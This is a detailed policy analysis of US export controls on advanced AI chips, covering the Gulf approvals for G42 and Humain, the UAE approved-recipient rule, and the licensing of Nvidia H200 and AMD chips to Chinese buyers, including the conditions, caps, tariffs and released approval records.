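Morrison Foerster reports that in the formal rescission of November 2026, BIS removed most of the provisions, including the controls on model weights, but kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing. That exception lets private companies receive chips for development, production or storage before delivery to the final user. An operator cannot use it to equip a data centre for training AI.

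It is less clear whether operators can still apply under the October 2024 version of the data centre VEU authorisation. Gayed writes at one point that BIS removed the whole framework, and at another that it removed the structure of caps. The rule amends part 748 of the regulations, which contains the VEU provisions, but BIS does not mention validated end users in its summary of the changes. Rescinding the Diffusion Rule would end the universal and national categories that it created, but not necessarily the October 2024 authorisation, which came first and had no country quotas.

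BIS is also not known to have approved a data centre operator under either version. The regulations require it to name every validated end user in a public list, which since October 2024 has had a column for the type of authorisation, so an approval should have been easy to spot. The government did prepare for approvals. A Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), gave exporters new filing codes for shipments to universal and national VEUs. But the codes do not show that anyone shipped anything under them, and BIS says it never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Without a known decision, nobody outside the government can tell how strictly the committee would have applied its open-ended factors.

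The November 2026 exemption now gives American operators part of what universal VEU status would have given them. An American company can build a data centre in Malaysia without the committee's approval and without staying under a 7% limit, while a Malaysian company building there needs a licence even if its security is better.

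## Approvals tied to agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, and both want to build some of the world's largest data centres. Both were in country group D:4 when the United States extended its chip licensing to that group in 2023, so they needed American permission to import the chips for them. The Trump administration negotiated with the two governments before it approved their companies, and asked for things that no data centre operator could offer alone.

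### The agreements of May 2025

During President Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, the UAE unveiled a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Its centrepiece is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies. The agreement behind it is the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

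The two governments announced the main terms, but neither is known to have published the full text. G42 would build the campus, and American cloud companies would run data centres there and serve customers across the region. The UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with protections against diversion.

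Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary version of the agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres in the country.

The Saudi plans gave a local company a larger role. Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, announced that it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, but the pledge covered the whole economy and did not commit the kingdom to matching each data centre at home with one in America.

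The UAE's investment promise seems to have affected when it received its chips. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department had issued the first licences under the May agreement only after the UAE made concrete plans to invest in return. Those licences were for American companies' projects, and G42 had to wait.

### The approvals of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, President Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, at an investment forum in Washington. Hours later, the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and Humain. Each company could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

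The statement contains two sentences about conditions. Commerce said the approvals depended on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements". It also said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The present tense suggests that officials were still working out some details when they announced the approvals. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) quotes the same phrase about rigorous requirements.

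An outsider could not tell from this who was allowed to rent the chips, how often the companies had to report, or what would happen if they broke the terms. BIS had been much more open about the validated end user programme for data centres, publishing a list of the documents an operator had to submit.

The quantity is also a little unclear. Nvidia's GB300 combines two Blackwell AI processors with one general-purpose processor, so 35,000 GB300s could mean 35,000 or 70,000 AI processors. The phrase "Blackwell chips" suggests the lower number, which most commentators have used. Commerce did not say how it would convert other models into GB300 equivalents.

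On the lower reading, the approvals were small compared with the plans. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman estimates that a gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips, or about two kilowatts per chip. The table applies that rate to the larger Gulf projects.

| Project | Power | Approximate number of chips | Multiple of one 35,000-chip approval |
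|---|---|---|---|
| One November 2025 approval | 70 MW | 35,000 | 1 |
| Planned data centre for Humain and Elon Musk's xAI | 500 MW | 250,000 | 7 |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | 500,000 | 14 |
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 MW | 2,500,000 | 71 |

Earlier on the day of the approvals, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times the number Commerce approved for it. Small approvals help a government keep its leverage, because the buyer has to come back for more and officials can review how it used the last batch. They also make planning harder for the buyer, which has to commit to land, power and buildings long before it knows how many chips it will get.

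### The UAE rule of July 2026

In July 2026 BIS replaced this arrangement for the UAE with a list of approved recipients. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) took effect on 10 July, four days before its publication in the Federal Register. BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group that gets the most favourable treatment.

Much of the rule is unrelated to AI. Approved recipients can now use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for sensitive goods going to close partners. The exception covers some military items, satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power. BIS also lifted restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programmes.

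Chips are where the UAE's treatment differs from that of other A:5 countries. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* notes that press coverage described advanced computing hardware as licence-free for the UAE, whereas the law firm calls the treatment of chips a "carve-out". A buyer needs no licence only if BIS has approved it:

| Recipient | Chips without a licence | STA | Expiry date |
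|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Other companies in the UAE | No | No | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or those agencies' contractors and grantees. A shipment can be licence-free only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are approved. The purchaser and any middleman do not need approval.

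BIS said that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. MGX is not on the approved list, so its suppliers still have to apply. Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, lists MGX with G42 and Core42 as a company that benefits. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that BIS's statement drew criticism because MGX had used a cryptocurrency linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment.

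The rule puts no limit on the number of chips an approved recipient may import. Eight months earlier, G42 could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. The rule also contains no security or reporting conditions for the chips, though it keeps the separate licence requirements for dangerous uses and users. Conditions may exist in the agreement between the governments or in letters to the companies. BIS approves validated end users for particular sites, but the public list shows only the word "reserved" in place of addresses for G42 and Core42.

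BIS expects the rule to eliminate only about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. For a company like G42, the benefit is that it can plan a large data centre without wondering whether the next licence will be granted.

#### Joining and leaving the list

A company that wants to join asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The decision can cover chips, STA or both. BIS must tell the company the result within five days and, if the company is approved, start adding it to the list.

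The Defense and Energy departments, either of which could have blocked a company from becoming a validated end user, have no stated role in this decision. The UAE procedure is quicker and leaves the choice to a few political appointees, which fits an approval based on a diplomatic agreement.

BIS gives a loose standard for applicants, based on American interests and the company's compliance record, but only in its discussion of STA. It describes the same application route for companies that want only chips, without giving criteria. It also does not explain how it chose the eight American companies, which do not include Anthropic, for example.

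G42 and Core42 lose their approval automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS issues another notice. By then they must "become U.S. companies" or apply again like anyone else. BIS does not define the phrase, which could mean incorporating in the United States, moving the headquarters there, or selling control to American owners. These options would have very different effects on who controls the chips, and a company backed by Abu Dhabi could incorporate in the United States without giving up much control.

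The rule has no procedure for removing anyone else, lists no grounds for removal, and does not require a warning or hearing. BIS could presumably remove a company by amending the rule, which export control law lets it do without asking for public comment first.

#### The reasons BIS gave

Most of the reasons concern the country rather than the companies. BIS cites decades of military cooperation against Iran and its allies, the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the "key role" it played in "advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American military campaign against Iran in 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the decision to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's Iran strategy.

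BIS also cites Emirati investment in the United States, which it values at over $1 trillion, but does not say how much of this the UAE has already spent. In March 2025 the UAE pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, so the figure may include money not yet spent.

The remaining reasons are more like those behind an ordinary export control decision. BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade, and has an export control officer there who works with local authorities. But it acknowledges that smugglers could exploit the country's ports and transport links.

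### Saudi Arabia and the November 2026 rule

Saudi Arabia has no such list. The July rule moved only the UAE out of Country Group D:4, so chips going to Saudi Arabia still need a licence, whoever buys them. Saudi Arabia also has close ties with Washington. In November 2025, President Trump announced that it would become a major non-NATO ally, and the two countries signed an AI partnership. BIS has not explained why it gave a standing approval to the UAE but not to Saudi Arabia.

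Humain has kept expanding under the licence system. Hancock reports that in October 2026 it announced plans with Nvidia to install about 27,000 more processors, starting before the end of the year. If these are GB300s, the November 2025 approval could cover them all, provided Humain had used no more than 8,000 of the 35,000 it allowed. The new capacity is 84 megawatts, of which 50 (about 60%) are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

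The November 2026 rule affects both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, although BIS's summary of it mentions neither. The new exemption for American companies covers only the five countries with a diversion risk, so an American company that can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence still needs a licence to equip one in Riyadh.

If G42 moves its headquarters to the United States to keep its place on that list, it might also qualify for the Malaysian exemption. BIS would then have opened five more countries to G42 through a condition it wrote for the UAE.

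The November rule also removes part of the legal basis for the July rule. BIS had kept the UAE licence requirement for the most powerful chips by continuing to enforce a worldwide requirement there, but it rescinded the worldwide requirement in November. The requirement for less powerful chips is more secure because BIS had written the UAE into the regulation by name. A seller dealing with an unlisted Emirati company therefore needs to check the amended section 742.6 of the regulations rather than rely on the July notice alone.

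Under the controls on rented computing, a seller needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. BIS put this requirement in part 744 of its regulations, and that part still binds companies on the UAE list. G42 can import chips without a licence for its own use or for an American customer, but not to rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese developer.

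Commerce has also warned that it may downgrade the export control status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE has more to lose than Saudi Arabia because of the status it gained in July.

### Which conditions are public

The American demands concern the security of the chips, investment or purchases, and diplomatic alignment. Published texts mention all of these, but mostly in general terms:

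| Condition | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the chips | The phrase "rigorous security and reporting requirements"; the bans on forbidden users and uses | The requirements themselves, and the penalties in each company's approval |
| Investment or purchases | The UAE's promise to match its data centres with investment in the United States; both countries' headline pledges | Any schedule, the method of counting, and the effect of falling short |
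| Diplomatic alignment | The military and diplomatic reasons for the July rule; the UAE's promise to align its regulations | What a government must do to earn or keep its status |

The investment condition appears mainly in press material. On the day of the July rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. In the rule, BIS praises Emirati investment and refers to the May 2025 framework, but does not make any approval depend on a particular sum. If the UAE invested half of what it promised, the shortfall would not bar shipments to G42 under the rule. BIS could still let G42's approval lapse in April 2027, and would not have to disclose that investment was the reason.

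Diplomatic alignment is even harder to apply as a test. The UAE's help against Iran can explain a decision afterward, but another government can't infer from it how much help would be enough. Companies also have no control over their government's alignment. An Emirati start-up with excellent security got its chance to join the list because of its government's conduct in a war.

BIS showed in 2024 that security requirements can be written precisely, and companies can meet them on their own. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as a site's layout or how inspectors choose what to check, but those reasons do not apply to a rule about how often an operator must count its chips.

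### Extending the model to other countries

The administration has tried to apply the approach of the Gulf agreements more generally. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete packages of American technology abroad. A group of companies proposes a package that includes chips, data centre services, models, security measures and applications. The group names the countries it wants to sell to and explains who will build, own and operate the data centres.

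The Commerce Department works with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office to choose among the proposals. The winners get priority for federal help such as loans, loan guarantees and political risk insurance. The president's order still requires every package to comply with export controls, so a consortium could win federal support for a data centre in Kenya and have to check whether the chips needed a licence.

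The programme mostly serves to attract foreign buyers, while licensing lets Washington withhold approval. Commerce used the programme's language when it announced the G42 and Humain approvals, promising to keep supporting exports of the "American AI technology stack" to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and other partners.

In March 2026, Reuters described a draft rule that would have explicitly tied chip approvals to commitments from the buyer's country. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering requiring that country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. Smaller orders would have faced lighter requirements. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft within weeks.

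Under the draft, governments would have known roughly when an order was large enough to need their involvement. The draft would also have applied to American allies that had never had to bargain for chips. The November 2026 rule uses a simpler arrangement based on destination and corporate headquarters, so large orders for most allied countries still require no promise of investment.

### Arguments over the bargains

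Supporters of these agreements argue that a deal with a government can secure help that a company cannot provide. G42 can secure its buildings and vet its customers, but only the UAE government can search cargo at a port, prosecute smugglers or change the country's export laws. Before 2025, American pressure had already led G42 to sell its Chinese investments and agree to remove Huawei equipment, around the time that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company.

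In the memo for the Middle East Institute, which has received funding from the UAE government, Soliman also contends that the United States must expand its total computing capacity through partnerships overseas to stay ahead of China. In Soliman's view, data centres in the Gulf would let American companies serve Asia and Africa, and other countries could copy the arrangement instead of buying Chinese technology. The Humain project with capacity for an American customer fits the claim about expanding American capacity. The claim about Chinese technology depends on whether Chinese suppliers could fill orders this large, which is as uncertain here as in the dispute over quotas.

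Matching investment addresses the common worry that America will lose its AI industry to countries with cheaper energy. If the UAE finances a gigawatt in Texas for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, at least half of their combined capacity will be in the United States. This works only if the UAE builds both, and neither government has published figures that would let outsiders check whether it does.

The main objection to tying approvals to investment is that investment is not evidence of security. A buyer that finances a data centre in Texas may be just as likely to leak chips as one that doesn't. If officials delay approving a safe buyer until it invests, they may also be tempted to approve an unsafe buyer because it has invested. Investment seems to have affected the timing of the October 2025 licences, but the licences don't show that anyone lowered the security standard.

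Critics also worry that the UAE could gain leverage over the United States. Once American companies run large data centres in Abu Dhabi and depend on Emirati money at home, punishing the UAE for a violation would hurt those companies too. The Commerce Department may then hesitate to carry out its threat to downgrade a country. Small approvals like those of November 2025 limit this problem better than an uncapped list does, because the government can stop approving new shipments before the dependence grows.

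BIS treats the UAE's role in the Iran conflict as a reason to trust it, but the conflict has also exposed Gulf data centres to Iranian weapons. Amazon reported in March 2026 that drones had struck two of its facilities in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Vetting customers and guarding against smuggling do not reduce that risk.

An emphasis on alignment with Washington can also displace other concerns, such as human rights. The Export Control Reform Act includes human rights among the foreign policy purposes of export controls, but BIS does not discuss human rights in the July rule, which lets the UAE's armed forces receive chips without a licence. Some members of Congress have accused the UAE of arming a militia in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the rule on national security grounds and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify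 about it.

The recipients also face political risks. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, Hancock reported that Gulf governments' immediate concern was whether the upheaval would slow US chip approvals. Members of Congress were using it to press for new chip controls in the annual defence bill. Nvidia reinstated Huang within days, but G42 and Humain had no control over the episode. Soliman told Hancock that the chip deals were safe because they "sit on government-to-government agreements". Those agreements protect the deals from turmoil at a supplier, but a quarrel between the governments could put the deals at risk however well the companies had guarded their chips.

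Soliman also wants the security requirements published, calling the November 2025 wording a "vague mandate." Soliman argues that public standards for site security, cybersecurity and leakage would give companies the certainty to invest. Critics could also use them to compare US requirements for G42 with those for buyers whose governments had less to offer.

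## Approved buyers in China

The United States has no partnership with China like the one behind the UAE's approvals. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. At the time, BIS still presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips that powerful there. The announcement did not specify who would approve the customers or how.

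According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), which cites a person familiar with the deliberations, Trump thought selling the H200 to China posed a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it enough to overwhelm Huawei. The H200 was a compromise because it could train advanced models but was older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which stayed off limits.

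BIS turned the announcement into a licensing policy on 15 January 2026. Many in Congress disliked the policy, and six days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance a bill restricting such exports (Roll Call, 2026).

### Which chips qualify

A seller must first check that the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that pass. The table compares them with a Blackwell chip, using the makers' published speeds without sparsity.

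| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is less than 1% under the TPP limit, so BIS probably chose 21,000 with that chip in mind.

Because the policy covers only exports from the United States, a seller has to bring chips made in Taiwan to America before sending them to China.

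### What the seller must certify

A chip that meets the limits gets case-by-case review only if the seller also supplies a nine-part certification or promises to supply it before export. Otherwise, BIS goes back to presuming denial. Because sellers can promise the certification, BIS can approve a sale before it has seen all the evidence. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

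#### Supply in the United States

The seller reports how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers and gives the chip's specifications, explaining any changes since launch. It also certifies that the exports will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, and that production for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

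The condition on factory capacity is easier to meet with chips that already exist, because selling them uses no new production capacity. Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips come from closely related production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If those lines are full, each new H200 for China could take the place of a Blackwell chip for an American customer.

#### The 50% cap

For each product, BIS also limits the total computing power, measured in TPP, that a seller can send to China and Macau. The limit is half the total that has gone to customers in the United States between the product's launch and the date of the application.

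Suppose Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H200s to American customers by the day it applied. (The figure is invented.) The calculation would be:

1,200,000 × 15,832 ≈ 19.0 billion TPP shipped in the United States

19.0 billion ÷ 2 = 9.5 billion TPP allowed for China and Macau

9.5 billion ÷ 15,832 ≈ 600,000 chips

If Nvidia had already exported 450,000 chips to China, it could send another 150,000. For a single chip model, total processing performance (TPP) cancels out, so the cap is one chip exported to China for every two sold in the United States.

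A chip designed only for China would have a cap of zero, because it would have no American sales. The cap also stops growing once American customers switch to newer models, so a seller has little room to build a business on selling older chips to China.

#### The buyer and its customers

The seller confirms that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. No party on the Entity List may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. The seller must get a description of how the buyer screens its own customers, and must describe the physical security at the site where the chips will be.

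If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, the seller must also list the intended remote users in China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries, along with users whose parent companies are based there. The list would be short for a bank running its own data centre, but for Alibaba's cloud business it would include nearly every customer, and new customers sign up constantly.

Cloud providers must not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees. This could matter a lot in China, where Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS does not mention open publication in the rule, so a buyer would have to ask. Cloud providers must also keep military users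 and Entity List companies from reaching such a model remotely, even indirectly, which is hard to guarantee for a public chatbot.

#### Testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller stated. The lab must have its headquarters and do its testing in the United States, and it must not have a financial stake in the seller or the buyer. It can test a sample of its choosing from each batch. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for sellers using that lab until they find another.

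This testing would catch a seller that had quietly shipped a better chip. It can't reveal anything about the buyer.

### The 25% charge

Trump wanted the government to take a share of the sales. The post announcing the policy promised that "$25%" would go to the United States, a slip that left the kind of payment unclear. A direct charge on the exports would have faced two legal problems. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* raised both when the administration sought a share of earlier sales of less powerful chips to China. The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, though the government may charge user fees. And section 4815(c) of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA, bars BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application.

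The administration responded by taxing the chips as they entered the United States. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that sellers routed the chips through the country so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation on 14 January 2026, the day before the BIS rule took effect, and exempted chips bound for American data centres. The requirement to test chips in the United States therefore also allows customs officers to tax them.

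A tariff is legally safer than an export tax because Congress has given the president broad powers over imports. A court might still consider the tariff's effect. These chips enter the United States only because BIS requires sellers to export them from there, and the tariff largely spares chips that stay. A challenger could argue that it is an export tax collected at import, a few days before the chips leave. Nvidia and AMD would be the obvious plaintiffs, but if they won, they might lose permission to sell the chips.

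The charge also gives the government a financial interest in approving more licences. If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, $1 billion of sales to China would bring in $250 million. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions. They pointed out that the United States used to reject China's attempts to negotiate on such terms.

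### The approvals in the released records

For almost a year the public knew little about who the "approved customers" were. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* recounts a May 2026 Reuters report that Commerce had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Then on 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that are normally confidential under ECRA.

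The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. Companies asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%. The table lists the largest entries that EconoTimes identifies and two smaller ones.

| Buyer | Main business | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Messaging, games, cloud | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | TikTok and other apps | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
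| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi | Ride-hailing | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | Short videos | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Web search | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | Electric cars | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |
| Other entries | | | | 307,868 |
| All approvals | | | | 879,868 |

Alibaba's 75,000 chips alone are 1.5 times the basic quota that the abandoned Diffusion Rule set for a country such as Poland.

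The overall rate of 26% is a share of chips, not of buyers or applications, so it does not show how selective BIS was about buyers. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, as saying that officials "approved about one out of every four" and were not approving everything "willy nilly". BIS could get that result by refusing three buyers out of four, which would suggest strict vetting of companies, or by approving every buyer for a quarter of what it wanted, which would only limit quantities.

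#### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

The Pentagon keeps a list of companies that it says help the Chinese military. According to the committee, the 2026 version includes Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. BIS approved 272,000 chips for those four companies, about 31% of the total.

The Pentagon added Tencent to its list in January 2025, well before any of these approvals. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that some of the buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. Those buyers must include at least one of Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, but Inquisitr does not give dates for each company.

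The timing of the listing may matter less than it seems, because the Defense Department reviews licence applications and could have objected to Alibaba on its own evidence before listing the company. Whether it did is not public. The list's main legal effect is to keep companies out of Pentagon contracts, and it does not itself ban exports. The January certification excludes military end users as BIS defines them and does not mention the Pentagon's list. A seller could therefore truthfully certify that Tencent was not a military end user under BIS's rules while the Pentagon called it a Chinese military company.

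Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that companies on the list got over 30% of the chips, and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. The figure is a share of approvals, although McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China".

#### Intermediaries and the risk of diversion

The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, was also worried about two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called "fake companies" and suspected fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported that their offices were empty and that they were connected to companies under national security sanctions. Neither company replied to CNBC's requests for comment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes requests to use possible smuggling fronts to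 help make sales. Mast said it would be a tremendous concern "if" BIS had approved them, which leaves open whether it did.

Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the committee. If Mast's suspicions about the two intermediaries are correct, at least some of those ratings were wrong. Because the ratings are all the same, they also don't help identify which applications deserve a closer look.

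#### What Commerce and the companies replied

A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information about denials as well as approvals, and that several government agencies take part in each decision. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, after a review lasting "more than half a year". The records, however, are dated 11 May 2026, only five months after Trump's announcement, so Nvidia may have been counting work on applications from before the announcement, or licences that came after May. AMD said it complies with US export control law.

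Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The report gives some support to Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, who said BIS seemed to approve licences "with little scrutiny", though a fast review can still be careful.

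### Do the certifications explain the approvals?

Most of the certifications do not depend on the buyer, so they cannot be the reason one Chinese company got chips and another did not. An H200 has the same total processing performance and lab test result whoever buys it, and the conditions on American supply depend on the seller. Only the checks on military use, customer screening, remote users and physical security depend on the buyer, and BIS has not published a standard for how good a buyer's screening or security must be.

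The quantities are even harder to derive from the rule. Seven of the nine entries behind the named buyers in the table are for exactly 75,000 chips, and a ride-hailing company and a cloud provider are unlikely to have both happened to need that many. BIS seems to have applied a ceiling of 75,000 chips per buyer from each supplier. Tencent and ByteDance each reached 150,000 because AMD's licences went to their subsidiaries. A company could not have learned from the January rule that there was a ceiling, or that buying from a second supplier could double it.

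The approvals are also hard to reconcile with the 50% cap. The AMD entries in the table total 300,000 chips. If they were all MI325Xs, AMD could export them all only if it had shipped at least 600,000 to American customers. Chipmakers rarely publish sales by model, so outsiders can't check whether it did. Since the cap applies to exports, BIS might also have approved more chips than the cap allows, expecting some sales to fall through.

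The named buyers are large companies with obvious civilian uses for AI, and most run consumer services. Officials may have preferred companies whose demand was easy to explain, but the pattern did not hold for long. In July 2026, *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the government had also cleared ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker that is not among the buyers reported from the May records. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. BIS considers reliability, among other factors, for any licence, so officials must have decided that ZTE had reformed, that the conditions were enough to control it, or that something else mattered more.

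Comparing an approved buyer with a similar one that BIS refused would be much more informative. If the refused company had weak customer screening, the certifications would look like real tests. If the two companies had nearly identical paperwork, BIS must have based its decision on something unpublished.

### Beijing's own approvals

Even when the United States licensed a sale, Chinese companies also needed permission from their own government. Beijing wants them to have enough computing power to compete in AI, but it also wants them to buy Chinese chips so that the country can stop depending on American ones. Its policy on the H200 has moved back and forth between these aims.

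In January 2026 Chinese customs blocked Nvidia's H200 chips. About two weeks later Beijing conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 between them, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. The Standard reported that officials had told technology companies to buy H200s only when necessary, and had discussed requiring them to buy domestic chips in a set ratio to H200s.

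In January, Beijing cleared more than 400,000 H200s for three companies, but US records show only 225,000 Nvidia chips for the same companies. By July, Beijing was the stricter of the two governments. Zafar (2026) reports in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* that it was considering letting companies buy 200,000 chips, less than half of what they had requested, and that the AI developer DeepSeek was on its shortlist.

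#### Why the chips went to Hong Kong

In August Beijing let small batches of H200 chips into the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, The Standard reported, citing the Financial Times. Regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest outside mainland China to protect domestic chipmakers, and suggested Hong Kong.

Hong Kong suits both governments because it is outside the mainland's customs area, but US export law has treated it as part of China since 2020. Chips there do not count as imports to the mainland, and the January policy can cover them, though it cannot cover chips in Singapore. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that the US licences require buyers to use the chips within China. The published rule does not include that condition, and Blockport is not a strong source, but if the report is right, Hong Kong may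 be the only place where a buyer could satisfy both governments.

Beijing's restriction makes computing power less convenient for its companies to get but does not deprive them of it, because engineers on the mainland can use chips in Hong Kong over the network. ByteDance and Tencent did not have data centres in Hong Kong at the time, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*.

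The Financial Times also reported that the American limit was 100,000 H200s per company, while the released records show 75,000. BIS may have raised the limit after May, but The Next Web found no source documenting a change.

### Shipments so far

The tables in the House committee's records mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped", meaning that on 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sales but the chips had not been shipped. A licence does not oblige the seller to deliver or the buyer to pay, so 879,868 chips is the most that could have been shipped under these approvals. The records do not show how many were eventually shipped.

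AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that deliveries had begun by 14 July, when Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* cites a Financial Times estimate that Nvidia had 500,000 H200s in stock, made mainly for China.

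Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the H200's family to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. The two deliveries to the mainland reported in August would account for only a quarter of them. The rest may have gone to Hong Kong or to buyers whose deliveries went unreported.

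On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions may have left few willing buyers, or the company may have wanted to avoid more trouble in Washington. Nvidia's previous chief executive had just resigned, and BIS had announced its new rule on Chinese companies renting chips abroad a day or two earlier.

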